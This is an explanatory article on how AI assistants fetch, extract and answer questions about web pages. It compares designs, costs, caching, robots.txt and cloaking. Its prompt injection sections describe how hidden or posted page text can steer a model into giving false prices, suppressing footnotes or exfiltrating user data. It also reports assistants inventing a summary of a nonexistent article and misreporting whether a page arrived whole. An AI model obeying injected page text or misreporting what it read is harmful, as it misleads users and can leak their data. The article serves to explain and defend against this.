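# Having a language model read a web page and answer questions about it: designs, accuracy and prompt injection

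## What a page-reading assistant does and what can go wrong

A page-reading assistant is software that uses a language model to read a web page and returns an answer instead of the page. A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Given a page followed by a question about it, a good model will usually continue with an answer.

Suppose a user is choosing an online backup service. They paste the address of its pricing page into a chat window and ask what the Pro plan costs, and the assistant answers that it costs $12 a month. The page has a table of three plans, a switch between monthly and yearly billing, the words "per user" in small grey type under each price, and a footnote about the price after the first year. The user sees none of this. Whether the answer is any good depends on five steps that the user doesn't see either.

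### From the question to the answer

The assistant first has to fetch the page. A model cannot open a web address by itself, so the software around it supplies tools, which are actions the model can request, such as fetching a page, sending an email or running a command. The software carries out each request and returns the result. An assistant built into a browser can often skip the fetch because the user already has the page open. *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini, Google's model, can draw on up to ten open tabs in the Chrome browser. The assistant may also read a saved copy instead of the live page. *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* (Willison, 2023) quotes a Microsoft executive confirming that the chat assistant in the Bing search engine read the latest snapshot in Bing's index and sent no live request to the site.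 Using a snapshot hardly matters for an encyclopedia article, but it might for a price.

The page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display and where. Extraction turns this code into the text the model receives. It discards styling and scripts, and often the layout too, so a table of three plans can become a string of figures with nothing to show which column each belongs to. Extraction can also keep too much, including hidden text, which is in the page's code but not visible to a person viewing the page. Most hidden text is harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers or the contents of an unopened menu.

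The software then places the extracted text in the model's context window, which holds all the text available to the model when it writes. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of words, and a long page may not fit. Some assistants use one model for everything. Others give the page's text to a separate reader model and pass only its answer to the main model, which talks to the user and uses the tools.

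When the model writes its answer, it can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the page, and its training data may include last year's price for the same plan. Faithfulness is the degree to which the page supports each statement in the answer, whether or not the page is true. A faithful answer can therefore easily be false. An early web-browsing model, asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Its developers attributed mistakes of this kind to unreliable sources.

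Last, the assistant displays the answer, with or without a link, a quotation, or some sign that it opened the page. Google's illustration of Gemini in Chrome shows a shop's product page beside the chat panel, so the user can check the answer against the page. A user who pastes a link into a chat window sees only the answer, not the page.

### A short history

Models have done this job in roughly its present form for five years. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse text versions of web pages by searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages, and then to compose an answer from those quotes. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing and a sidebar for its Edge browser that could summarise the page on screen, using a lengthy financial report as the example. Within weeks OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing plugin, which The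 Decoder traced back to the WebGPT work, and summarising a link became a common request. Google brought Gemini to Chrome for desktop users in the United States on September 18, 2025, and OpenAI launched its own browser on October 21, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). OpenAI later announced, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, that Atlas would end on August 9, 2026, and pointed users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. That same month Gemini in Chrome reached Android phones across the United States, according to Sood (2026) in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*.

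### Why a model has no built-in boundary between a page and an instruction

During the reading step, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the page text as one sequence. It should follow the instructions and the question, and only analyse the page. Other kinds of software enforce this distinction by design. A database, for instance, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that it never runs text from the name field as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models have nothing equivalent, and that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

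Developers label each stretch of text to show whether it came from the user, the developer or a tool, and they train models to weigh each source accordingly. This helps, but the labels are part of the same input as the text they describe, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

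Even when no attack is involved, a language model can mistake a user's own words for part of a pasted text. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested this with 300 editing requests in which a user pastes a text, asks for a revision, and then types a stray remark on the line below. The model receives the text and the remark as one block, with no label showing where the pasted text ends. All 20 models tested sometimes worked the remark into the revised text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One turned "I barely slept last night" into a sentence about a sleepless night in the middle of a technical question. Adding a blank line before the remark produced no significant improvement in any model, but putting explicit markers around the pasted text did so in 19 of the 20. With markers, the rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and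 from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates fell to zero when an instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers was added.

In this case, the model mistook the user's words for part of the document, and nobody was trying to trick it. The dangerous confusion is the reverse, but the same information is missing in both. The result is fairly encouraging about ordinary mistakes, which good marking nearly eliminates, but it may not hold against an adversary who writes text to defeat the marking.

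Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot, under stated assumptions. A model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it uses the same table of vectors for trusted and untrusted text. Take one of the model's internal representations and try to guess which kind of text it came from. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest error rate that any guesser can reach is

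error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 when they are distributed identically to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect guesser is wrong one time in twenty. The error vanishes only if there is no overlap at all.

The overlap is obvious for single words, because "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. For the later internal states, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it, and a critic should question that assumption. They prove that no model can guarantee that its decisions, such as whether to call a tool, stay the same when the same content arrives in a different encoding. This property is also narrower than immunity to manipulation, since a model that followed the instructions on every page in every encoding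 would satisfy it. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee of this property but doesn't show how often a given model will fail.

The proof also does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let an outside program decide on tool use. *ASIDE* (2025) tries something close to separate processing. It rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that a word is represented differently in an instruction than in a document. The modified models separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. An outside program is the more practical option today. It can stop an email from being sent, but it does much less for someone who only wants to know a price, because the harm there would be in the answer rather than in an action.

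### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, posted on September 12, 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown GPT-3 following an instruction inside a passage instead of translating the passage. Willison noted that developers were building products the same way, by adding a customer's text to a prewritten instruction. He hoped models could be given instructions and data separately, as databases can. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

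In those first cases the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a method they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead leaves text where an assistant is likely to retrieve it. They tried it on the Edge sidebar soon after its launch and found that instructions hidden from the person viewing the page affected the model.

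This is the variety that matters for page-reading assistants. A hostile page is one with text meant to manipulate a model that reads it, put there by the page's owner or by someone else who can post on it. Many people fall into the second group. In Google's illustration of Gemini in Chrome, the user asks for a summary of a sleeping bag's reviews, and on most shopping sites strangers write the reviews.

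### Three failures that look the same

If the user in the backup service example would actually pay $15 a month, the assistant could have arrived at $12 in at least three ways. The sentence on the screen would be the same in all of them.

The model may answer without having received the page. In March 2023, when ChatGPT could not open links, Willison asked it to summarise four news articles whose addresses he had made up. It declined three, two because the headlines in the addresses were absurd and one because it judged the date to be in the future. The fourth address looked plausible, and ChatGPT wrote a convincing summary of an article that did not exist. ChatGPT can now browse, but Willison warned in 2024 that other tools might still behave this way. Now the more likely failure is probably that the fetch returns an error or a login screen and the model gives a price from its training data.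 A well-designed tool can make the failure visible, as Bing did when it had no copy of a page. It replied that the article was not available and offered what it had found elsewhere.

The model may also have received the page but misreported it, by taking the figure from the yearly column. Nakano and colleagues found that their model's false statements were typically slips in paraphrasing or combining sources, and few were wild inventions. They also found it hard to get human raters to spot the subtle errors, which is not very surprising, since such errors have the right form and vocabulary and sit next to correct statements.

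Someone may instead have put text in the page, visible or hidden, to manipulate the model into reporting the lower figure and leaving out the footnote. Greshake and colleagues listed wrong summaries, suppressed facts and undisclosed advertising among the possible results of such an injection, along with exfiltration, which means sending a user's private data to an outsider.

These failures need different remedies. A record of what the software fetched will reveal a missing page. A stronger model will misread less often, but it won't help if the model never received the page. Comparing the answer with the extracted text catches misreporting but can miss manipulation. If hidden text contains a false price, the answer matches the extracted text but contradicts the page a person would see.

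### What the user no longer sees

Even a correct answer leaves out information the user would have seen on the page. The first loss is the exact wording, which matters because "From $12" and "$12" are different offers, and so are "cancel at any time" and "cancel at any time before renewal". Layout carries information too. A price with a line through it is an old price, and experienced shoppers know to check the small type under a large number. People also judge a site as they read it, from signs such as a misspelt address, a countdown timer or a page that nobody has updated in years. Those signs are missing from the assistant's answer, which reads the same whether the shop is dubious or reputable.

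An assistant's answer may inspire more confidence than the page itself would have. Nakano and colleagues worried that their model's answers looked more authoritative than those of plain GPT-3, partly because they included citations, and that readers would rely on them too much. They also noticed that the model usually accepted a question's assumptions. Someone who asks for "the" price of a plan will tend to get one price, even if the page lists several. Greshake and colleagues expected manipulation to be most dangerous where information is hard to verify, as in long documents or a foreign language, and those are the pages people most want an assistant to read.

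Omissions are the hardest loss to notice. A user who doubts the $12 can search the page for it, but nothing in the answer would prompt them to look for the footnote about the second year.

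## Choosing which model reads the page and what it returns

Published tools differ in how much of a page's text they keep after fetching it and in which model reads that text. The full text can go to the model that answers the user or to a separate reader model. A program can also shorten the page before a model reads it. Or the assistant can use a copy that a search engine stored earlier instead of fetching the live page.

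A tool can combine these designs, for example by sending a stored copy of a page to a reader model, and some tools offer more than one. Each design loses different information, so a user who knows which one produced the answer "$12 a month" has a better idea of what to doubt.

### Giving the full text to the model that answers

Anthropic offers this design through its API, which lets other companies' software call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude decides from the conversation that it needs a particular page, Anthropic's servers retrieve the page's full text, and the text enters Claude's context window as a document. Claude then writes its answer using the document.

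Mistral does much the same for ordinary users of its chat assistant, Le Chat. According to Mistral's *Open URL*, a user pastes a link and a question, and Le Chat keeps the page in context for the rest of the conversation. The user can paste a second link and ask how the two products differ. The reply also carries an "Opened Page" label, which helps users distinguish a summary of a real page from an invented one, such as ChatGPT's 2023 summary of an article that didn't exist. Browser side panels usually follow this design too.

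With the full text in context, nobody has to guess in advance which parts will matter. Someone who asks about the price can then ask about cancelling, because the terms are still there. The model can also quote the original wording. Anthropic's API can attach the supporting passage to a statement, along with the passage's exact position in the document. These citations are off unless the developer turns them on, according to the November 2026 version of the Chinese documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*.

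The main objection is the amount of text. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kB comes to about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page of 100 kB to about 25,000, and much of that may be useless to the person asking. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports a test in which Claude fetched a short page through the API and estimated that roughly the first 60–65% of the characters it received were navigation. This figure is rough because it is a model's own estimate for a single page. Menus do tend to come first, though, so a tool that cuts long pages at a fixed length will keep the menus and lose the end of the article.

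The other objection is that any hostile text on the page goes straight to the model that holds the tools.

### A separate reader model: Claude Code's WebFetch

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, works the other way round. Its main model may spend hours on a program and look up dozens of pages along the way, and it normally sees none of them in full. It relies on a tool named WebFetch, which Anthropic's *Tools reference* described in September 2026. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, had watched the tool run in October 2025 and recorded details that the documentation leaves out, some of which Anthropic may have changed since. A fetch goes through these steps:

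1. The main model calls WebFetch with an address and a question about the page. It writes the question itself, based on whatever it is working on. In the stricter permission modes the user has to approve the fetch, unless the site is on a list of approved ones.
2. Claude Code sends the site's hostname (example.com, but not the rest of the address) to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code keeps the result for five minutes, and a setting turns the check off.
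3. The software fetches the page. If the address redirects to a different site, WebFetch returns the new address instead of following it, and the main model has to make a second call.
4. WebFetch converts the HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, links and tables with ordinary characters. Users can't configure this step.
5. It cuts long pages at a fixed number of characters. In October 2025 the limit was 100 KB of text.
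6. A small, fast model reads what remains and answers the question.
7. The answer goes to the main model. For most fetches, the page's text does not.

WebFetch also keeps each response for 15 minutes by default, so a second question about the same page soon afterwards needs no new download.

When Shilkov looked, the small model was Claude Haiku 3.5. It received a single message containing the page's text, the question and a few rules, in that order. The rules told it to be concise, rely only on the text above, keep each quotation to 125 characters, and reword everything outside quotation marks. Shilkov guessed that the quotation rules were a copyright precaution. Since 125 characters is about twenty words, a forty-word cancellation clause could reach the main model only in fragments or as a paraphrase, and the errors of Nakano and colleagues' browsing model typically came from paraphrasing.

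Shilkov speculated that the tool requires a question because full pages are expensive for a large model to read and crowd out the code it is working on. He also thought an attacker would find it harder to get an instruction past two models than past one.

The 2026 documentation doesn't name the small model. An October 14, 2026 entry in Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code mentions page reads "on the caller's own model", which implies that the small model doesn't always read the page.

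Using an extra model also adds another possible point of failure. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.212, if the service running the small model was overloaded, its error message could reach the main model as if it were text from the page. Claude Code now retries the request and returns a proper error if it still fails.

Other developers have adopted the same pattern. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building assistants, has a fetch tool that offers both designs. Its reference page, *strands.vended_tools.web_fetch.web_fetch*, lists the separate reader as the default and recommends the full-page mode for agents that need whole pages for their reasoning. The tool cuts pages at 50,000 characters and visibly marks the cut, so the reader model can report that it received only part of the page.

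Claude Code can also delegate a whole task, not just the reading of a single page. Its main model can start a subagent, a second model session with its own context window, which may open many pages and then return one result. According to Anthropic, the main model receives only that result, not the steps behind it. If the subagent uses WebFetch, a sentence on a web page passes through three models (the one WebFetch uses, the subagent and the main model) before the user reads some version of it.

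### How the question decides what gets left out

Anthropic describes WebFetch as "lossy by design" because the main model's question determines what comes back, and the model usually writes that question before seeing any of the page.

Suppose the user asks what the backup service's Pro plan would cost a team of eight over two years. The main model sends WebFetch to the pricing page with the question "What does the Pro plan cost?" The reader model finds the table and correctly answers that it costs $12 per user per month. The text it read also included a footnote about the price after the first year, but the question didn't cover that. The main model correctly multiplies 12 by 8 by 24 and reports $2,304. If the footnote raises the price to $15 in the second year, the real cost is $2,592.

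Suppose the user then asks whether the price ever goes up. The main model has only one sentence from the page, which doesn't mention an increase, so it may well reply that the page doesn't mention one. The documentation warns that a missing detail "may only mean the prompt didn't ask about it", where the prompt is the main model's question. If the footnote came after the point where WebFetch cut the page, even a specific question would bring back a wrong answer.

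A model with the full text can also overlook a footnote, but the footnote is still in its context window when the user asks the follow-up question.

"The page doesn't mention it" is therefore the least trustworthy answer from this kind of assistant. That answer is a claim about the whole page, but the reader model may have been asked about only part of it. If the reader model reports a price and quotes the line it came from, the user can search the page for that line.

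Anthropic recommends asking Claude to fetch the page again with a more specific question. For example, the user can ask it to check whether the price changes after the first year. A broad first question also helps. Asking for every price on the page, with its billing period, conditions and footnotes, would have revealed the increase even if nobody suspected it. The answers are longer this way but still far shorter than the page.

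The other recommendation is to bypass the reader model with curl, a standard program that downloads a page as the server sends it. The main model then has to work with raw HTML. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output. If the output is longer, the main model receives a preview and the location of a file it can search. It can still miss relevant text if it doesn't think of the right search terms.

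### What ten pages cost

AI companies charge more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. In autumn 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, cost $0.10 and $0.50. Haiku's rates are five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so sending it one page at a time is cheaper.

Suppose an assistant has to compare ten backup services and opens one 100 kB documentation page for each. At 25,000 tokens a page, that makes 250,000 tokens. If Opus reads them all in full, the reading costs

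250,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.00

With Haiku as the reader model, somebody still has to read all ten pages, but at a fortieth of the price. Assume that each answer is 300 tokens long:

| Step | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku reads ten pages | 250,000 | $0.025 |
| Haiku writes ten answers | 3,000 | $0.0015 |
| Opus reads ten answers | 3,000 | $0.012 |
| Total | | about $0.04 |

The gap grows if the assistant opens the pages one after another. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole context each time, and the first page has been sent ten times by the time the model reads the tenth. In total Opus receives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pages' worth of text, which is 1,375,000 tokens or $5.50 at the full rate. Caching lowers the total to about $1.23, before any charge for storage, because Anthropic can store text that the model has already processed and charge $0.20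 per million tokens to reuse it. With a reader model, the repeated text is only a few short answers, and resending them adds about five cents at the full rate and almost nothing with caching.

Space in the context window can matter as much as money. Ten such pages fill a quarter of the million-token window of current Opus models and would overflow the 200,000-token window that some setups still use.

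A separate reader saves money only if it is a cheap model. If a developer doesn't name a reader model, the Strands tool uses the main model for both roles. The cost of reading ten pages then goes back to slightly more than a dollar, though the main model's context stays small.

An assistant built to answer one question about one ordinary page has little reason to use a separate reader model. Opus can read 2,500 tokens for one cent, so the user would gain almost nothing from the separate model and would lose the page's exact wording.

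Cost also isn't a good reason to ask too little. Asking Haiku one more question about the same 100 kB page costs about 0.4 cents, including the cost of having Opus read the answer. The assistant could ask about 25 such questions for the price of having Opus read the page once. Each question adds some delay, but the bigger problem is that the main model lacks the information to decide what else to ask.

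### Letting code cut the page down

*Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Anthropic, 2026) describes dynamic filtering, a feature Anthropic released in February 2026. Claude writes a short program that runs over the fetched page outside the context window, and only the program's output reaches Claude. On the pricing page, the program might keep only the table rows that contain the word "Pro".

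Anthropic tested the feature on two benchmarks that involve searching many websites. Each BrowseComp question has a single answer that is deliberately hard to find. Filtering raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33.3% to 46.6%, and that of Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6%. DeepsearchQA questions require complete sets of answers, which are scored for correctness and completeness. Sonnet's score there rose from 52.6% to 59.4%, and Opus's from 69.8% to 77.3%. The average gain was 11 percentage points, with 24% fewer input tokens. This fits Anthropic's explanation that irrelevant material in the context makes responses worse. The gain is probably smaller for a question about one page, because there is less text to filter out.

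Using fewer tokens didn't always lower the cost. Token use weighted by price went down for Sonnet 4.6 but up for Opus 4.6. Claude has to write the filtering program, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, keeping a 25,000-token page out of the context saves enough to pay for 5,000 tokens of code. Keeping out an ordinary 2,500-token page pays for only 500, which a short program can easily use up.

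Code copies text exactly, which is an advantage over a reader model. A program that selects a table row passes on "From $12" intact, while a reader model might drop the "From". But a program selects text by its form, so it can miss relevant text. The footnote about the second year may not contain the word "Pro", and a filter that keeps only matching rows would then remove it, just as a narrow question would. The asterisk beside the price might survive and prompt a second look.

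According to Anthropic, by November 2026 filtering worked with Claude models from version 4.6 onward. The newest version of the tool also lets developers leave the fetched page out of the API's response once a program has processed it. The response includes the page by default, and keeping it lets developers check answers later against the text that was fetched, even if the page has since changed.

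### Answering from a stored copy

By default, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex takes its web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that this reduces exposure to prompt injection from live pages, but it still advises developers to treat the results as untrusted.

Organisations can restrict ChatGPT in a similar way. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode, on by default for some regulated customers, in which ChatGPT uses only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or cached. If a page isn't among them, the user has to supply the text or, where the workspace allows it, switch to live search. Coverage and freshness vary by site, language, region and type of content, so a small shop's price list in a less common language may well be old or missing.

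Codex added an "indexed" web search mode on June 22, 2026. According to *Indexed Web Search* (2026), this mode sends live search queries but opens only addresses that the server has approved. Before that, users had to choose between the stored index and unrestricted access to the open web.

When an answer comes from a stored copy of a page, the user needs to know how old the copy is, but answers often leave this out. Tools that fetch pages live don't entirely avoid the problem, because they keep copies too. Anthropic's API tool may return a cached page unless the developer bypasses the cache. Anthropic recommends bypassing it only when the user asks for fresh content or the source changes quickly, because this adds delay. The tool returns the retrieval time with each page, so an assistant could easily show that time next to a price.

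### Matching the design to the question

The full text is best for a single page whose wording matters, such as a contract or a refund policy, preferably with citations switched on. This costs a few cents at most for a page of ordinary length. A reader model is better when an assistant needs one fact from each of many pages, as long as the assistant asks for conditions as well as figures. Code suits tables and long lists because the data to extract follows a regular format. A stored copy is reasonable for material that changes slowly, and in some workplaces it is the only option.

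The table shows the cost of processing ten 100 kB pages once each, with Opus 5.5 as the main model and Haiku 5.5 as the reader model.

| Design | Cost | What gets lost | What the user can check | Which model meets untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the answering model's context | About $1.00, and more each time the software resends the pages | Anything that extraction drops or a length limit cuts off | Quoted passages, if the developer has turned citations on | The model that answers, which often holds the tools too |
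| Separate reader model | About $0.04 | Also anything the question didn't cover, and most of the exact wording | The question and the reader model's answer, if the software shows them; otherwise only the page itself | The reader model; the main model meets only its answer, which can still carry text from the page |
| Code filter | Opus reads only what the filter keeps, but writes the program at $20 per million tokens | Anything the program didn't select, often including footnotes | The program and the exact text it kept, if the software shows them | The model that answers, but only the text that passes the filter |
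| Stored copy | Depends on which model reads the copy | Recent changes, and every page missing from the index | The live page, which may no longer match the copy | Whichever model reads the copy |

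## Getting the page's text to the model

The page's text often doesn't reach the model, and then the choice of design doesn't matter. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) found that most failures happened before any model had seen the page, although Saxton had expected Claude Code's summaries to be the weak point. These were small, informal tests of one product, run over two days in September 2026, so they can't show how often fetches fail in general. But they did turn up almost every obstacle to getting a page to a model.

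### Blocklists and robots.txt

The assistant's provider can block a fetch. In Saxton's tests, Anthropic's blocklist stopped fetches from Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge before any request went out. Claude's search tool rejected The Guardian in a similar way. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria.

Site owners state their own wishes in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address that lists which automated visitors may read which parts of the site. Nothing enforces it. Anthropic runs three bots, and a site can set different rules for each: one collects text that may go into training, one builds a search index, and one, Claude-User, fetches a page when a user asks about it. Only the last matters to someone who has just pasted a link. On September 14 Saxton read the robots.txt files of 35 hand-picked sites, mostly British news, shopping, travel and reference sites:

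| Rule for Anthropic's bots | Sites | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the bot that fetches pages for users | 11 | The Guardian, New York Times, CNN, Amazon UK |
| Partly blocks that bot | 1 | eBay UK |
| Blocks only the training bot | 7 | BBC, Financial Times, Nature |
| Blanket rule for all bots | 4 | Reuters, Reddit, X |
| No rule naming Claude | 11 | Wikipedia, GOV.UK, Booking.com |
| Explicitly allows all three bots | 1 | MoneySavingExpert |

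Anthropic's blocklist differs from these files. The BBC's file allows Claude-User, but Anthropic's check stopped the fetch. CNN and Amazon passed the check even though their files block Claude-User.

Eleven out of 35 is a high share, probably because the list includes many news publishers. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found such rules on only 7% of about 4,700 popular sites.

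Whether robots.txt has any effect depends on the company that runs the assistant. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, built two websites, hid unguessable codes in their pages, and asked models from several companies about those pages while logging every request. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before nearly all of its page requests, and OpenAI's never did. OpenAI says the rules may not apply because a person starts each of these fetches. This argument has some merit, since browsers ignore robots.txt too. But many publishers object that people who use an assistant, unlike those who use a browser, usually don't visit the site.

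Bots that read robots.txt don't always obey it. Kim, Bock and colleagues found in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) that compliance varied a lot between bots and fell as the rules got stricter. Anthropic says all three of its bots honour the file, but Claude Code fetched an Amazon page that Amazon's robots.txt disallows for Claude-User.

### Refusals and bot checks

A server can also refuse to send a page. CNN returned error code 451 to Claude but sent the normal page in response to an ordinary request. Booking.com's page came back blank, and when Saxton requested it directly, the site's firewall returned a test meant to distinguish people from bots.

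Chen, Chen and Karray measured how much a site's response depends on the user-agent, the line of text that identifies the program requesting a page. They requested each page as the Chrome browser and again with only that line changed. When they used the name of ChatGPT's fetcher, 74% of sites sent the same page, 5% sent an altered one and 21% refused. When they used the name of an unknown bot, only 5.7% refused.

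However, these requests came from a university network, not from OpenAI, and many sites refuse a well-known fetcher's name because they can't verify it. The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch 14%, while sites blocked only 2%. The one-in-five figure is therefore too pessimistic for a large company's assistant, but about right for an open-source one that honestly gives an AI fetcher's name and can't prove it.

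A site's robots.txt is a poor guide to whether the site will serve a user-triggered fetcher. Of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed such a fetcher, 62% served it anyway, and 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow it.

### Pages that arrive empty

Many sites send a nearly empty page and use JavaScript to fill it in once it opens in a browser. Software that downloads the page without running the JavaScript gets the nearly empty version. Saxton fetched Skyscanner this way and got little more than a heading.

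In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, none of the fetchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ran scripts. The fetchers also seemed to discard everything inside a page's script tags, including text that can be read without running any code. One example of such text is JSON-LD, which describes the page's contents for software and appears on about 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked.

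File formats cause similar losses. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them. Given the same text under five format labels, it accepted two and rejected three, so acceptance depended on the label rather than the contents.

The server usually reports an empty page as a success, with the web's standard success code, 200. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 pages twice over three days in October 2026, once with a simple download and once in a full browser. The simple download got a 200 for 60% of the pages, and 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. They held empty frames, bot checks, error messages, or the site's homepage in place of a missing article. A model assigned these labels, and a closer review of 300 responses suggested that it was somewhat too strict. On the part of the sample the review covered,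 the estimate fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

Opening every page in a real browser helps, but it raised the median time per page from 1.6 seconds to 19.7. The browser also failed on 6.5% of the pages that the simple download had read correctly. Zhang proposes downloading each page first and opening the browser only if the text has fewer than 930 characters, the site redirected the request to its homepage, or the text resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. These checks are easy to add. In a simulation on 920 pages that returned HTTP status 200, this policy got usable text about as often as opening every page in a browser (81.4% against 80.3%) and took 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6. It also cut the share of bad responses that went unnoticed from 25.7% to 7.8%.

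### Long pages

Published limits on page length go out of date quickly. *Platform Comparisons*, part of a project called Agent Ecosystem Testing, is undated, but its tests date from May 2026 or earlier. It gives the default limit of Anthropic's API tool as about 20,700 characters or 100 KB, depending on how one counts. The coding assistant Cursor cut pages at anything from 28 KB to more than 240 KB, depending on which fetching method it used. Google's and OpenAI's APIs and GitHub Copilot showed no fixed limit, but one of Copilot's tools returned selected excerpts and dropped whole sections between them.

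By autumn 2026 the limits seemed to have changed. Chen, Canini and colleagues placed codes at several depths in pages of up to 2 MB. The OpenAI and Anthropic models returned every code, but xAI's returned only those in the first half megabyte and gave no notice that the page had been cut off. The median popular homepage in the study was 158 KB, so that limit rarely matters for an ordinary page, though it could easily matter for a long set of terms or a full product catalogue.

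A model's own account of whether it received the whole page is unreliable. In the Agent Ecosystem tests, Claude wrongly attributed missing text to JavaScript when a character limit had cut it off, and other assistants called incomplete pages complete. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw* therefore relies on character counts of the tool's output instead of the model's account. Some products don't expose that output. Cursor returned 1.9 KB in one session and 5.6 KB in another from the same address, according to *Key Findings for Cursor's Web Fetch Behavior, Cursor-interpreted*, and an outsider can't tell why.

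### Old copies

Chen, Canini and colleagues measured how long old copies last by asking about a page, changing it, and asking again. OpenAI's answers stayed out of date for about half an hour, and some for longer, because the model often kept giving the old text even after the fetcher had downloaded the new version. Anthropic's and xAI's stayed out of date for a day or more. All three companies reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer another, so even a user's first question about a price may be answered from yesterday's page.

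The same happens on real sites. When the researchers asked Anthropic's model about 90 homepages that change often, 65% of its answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old.

If a page was down when somebody first asked about it, Anthropic's tool also kept reporting the error after the site had recovered, for the roughly 11 hours that the researchers kept checking. It is therefore worth opening a page directly when the tool reports that it is down.

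A simple workaround is to add a meaningless parameter, such as "?x=1", to the end of the address. All three services then treated it as a new page and fetched a fresh copy. Most sites ignore the extra parameter.

### Different pages for different visitors

Some sites set their prices, currency or language by where a request comes from, which for most assistants is a data centre and not the user's home. Chen, Canini and colleagues traced OpenAI's requests to a network owned by Microsoft, and Anthropic's to networks owned by Google and Amazon. xAI's came from about 1,260 networks. Of a sample of 100 they checked by hand, 62 belonged to internet or phone companies, about half of them in South America. Someone in Germany who asks xAI's assistant what a backup plan costs could well get the price for Brazil.

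Sites can also prepare a separate version for AI visitors. Serving different content to different visitors is called cloaking, and *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes three ways a server can tell visitors apart: by declared name, by network address, or by whether they run JavaScript.

Time magazine is the best-documented case of a publisher giving AI systems a version of its articles that human readers never see. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that Time was converting its articles to plain Markdown for AI systems and selling ads in those copies, with Ally Bank among the first buyers. Each ad is a set of questions and answers about the brand, labeled "sponsored content."

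Lane (2026, *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*) requested the same articles under the names of different browsers and bots. Chrome and Google's search crawler got the normal page. Every bot from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity got the Markdown version, including the bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. About a quarter of those Markdown pages had an ad between the headline and the article, and the ad made up 41% to 70% of the document. Lane points out that the ad's label appears only at the top, so software that splits the page into pieces can separate the advertiser's claims from the label.

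Lane's first round of tests had wrongly suggested that Time blocked several of these bots. Time's network was refusing Lane's testing program, which it could recognise by the way the program opened a connection. Anyone who checks a site for cloaking should repeat the test with a second program.

Cases like Time's seem to be rare. Chen, Chen and Karray found that 3.2% to 4.6% of sites sent altered content to bots with AI names, but 2.9% also did so for the unknown bot, so most of the alterations come from how sites treat anything that isn't a browser. After reviewing the differences by hand, they found four sites whose pages addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. One was a major news publisher with a bank's sponsored copy.

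Requesting Markdown is a more common cause of differences. A browser that asked for Markdown got different text on 6.2% of sites, a higher share than for requests sent under any AI name. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's requests to every server list Markdown as the preferred format. This usually saves tokens and gives cleaner text, but the model may read a document the user can't see by opening the link.

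### Extraction and hidden text

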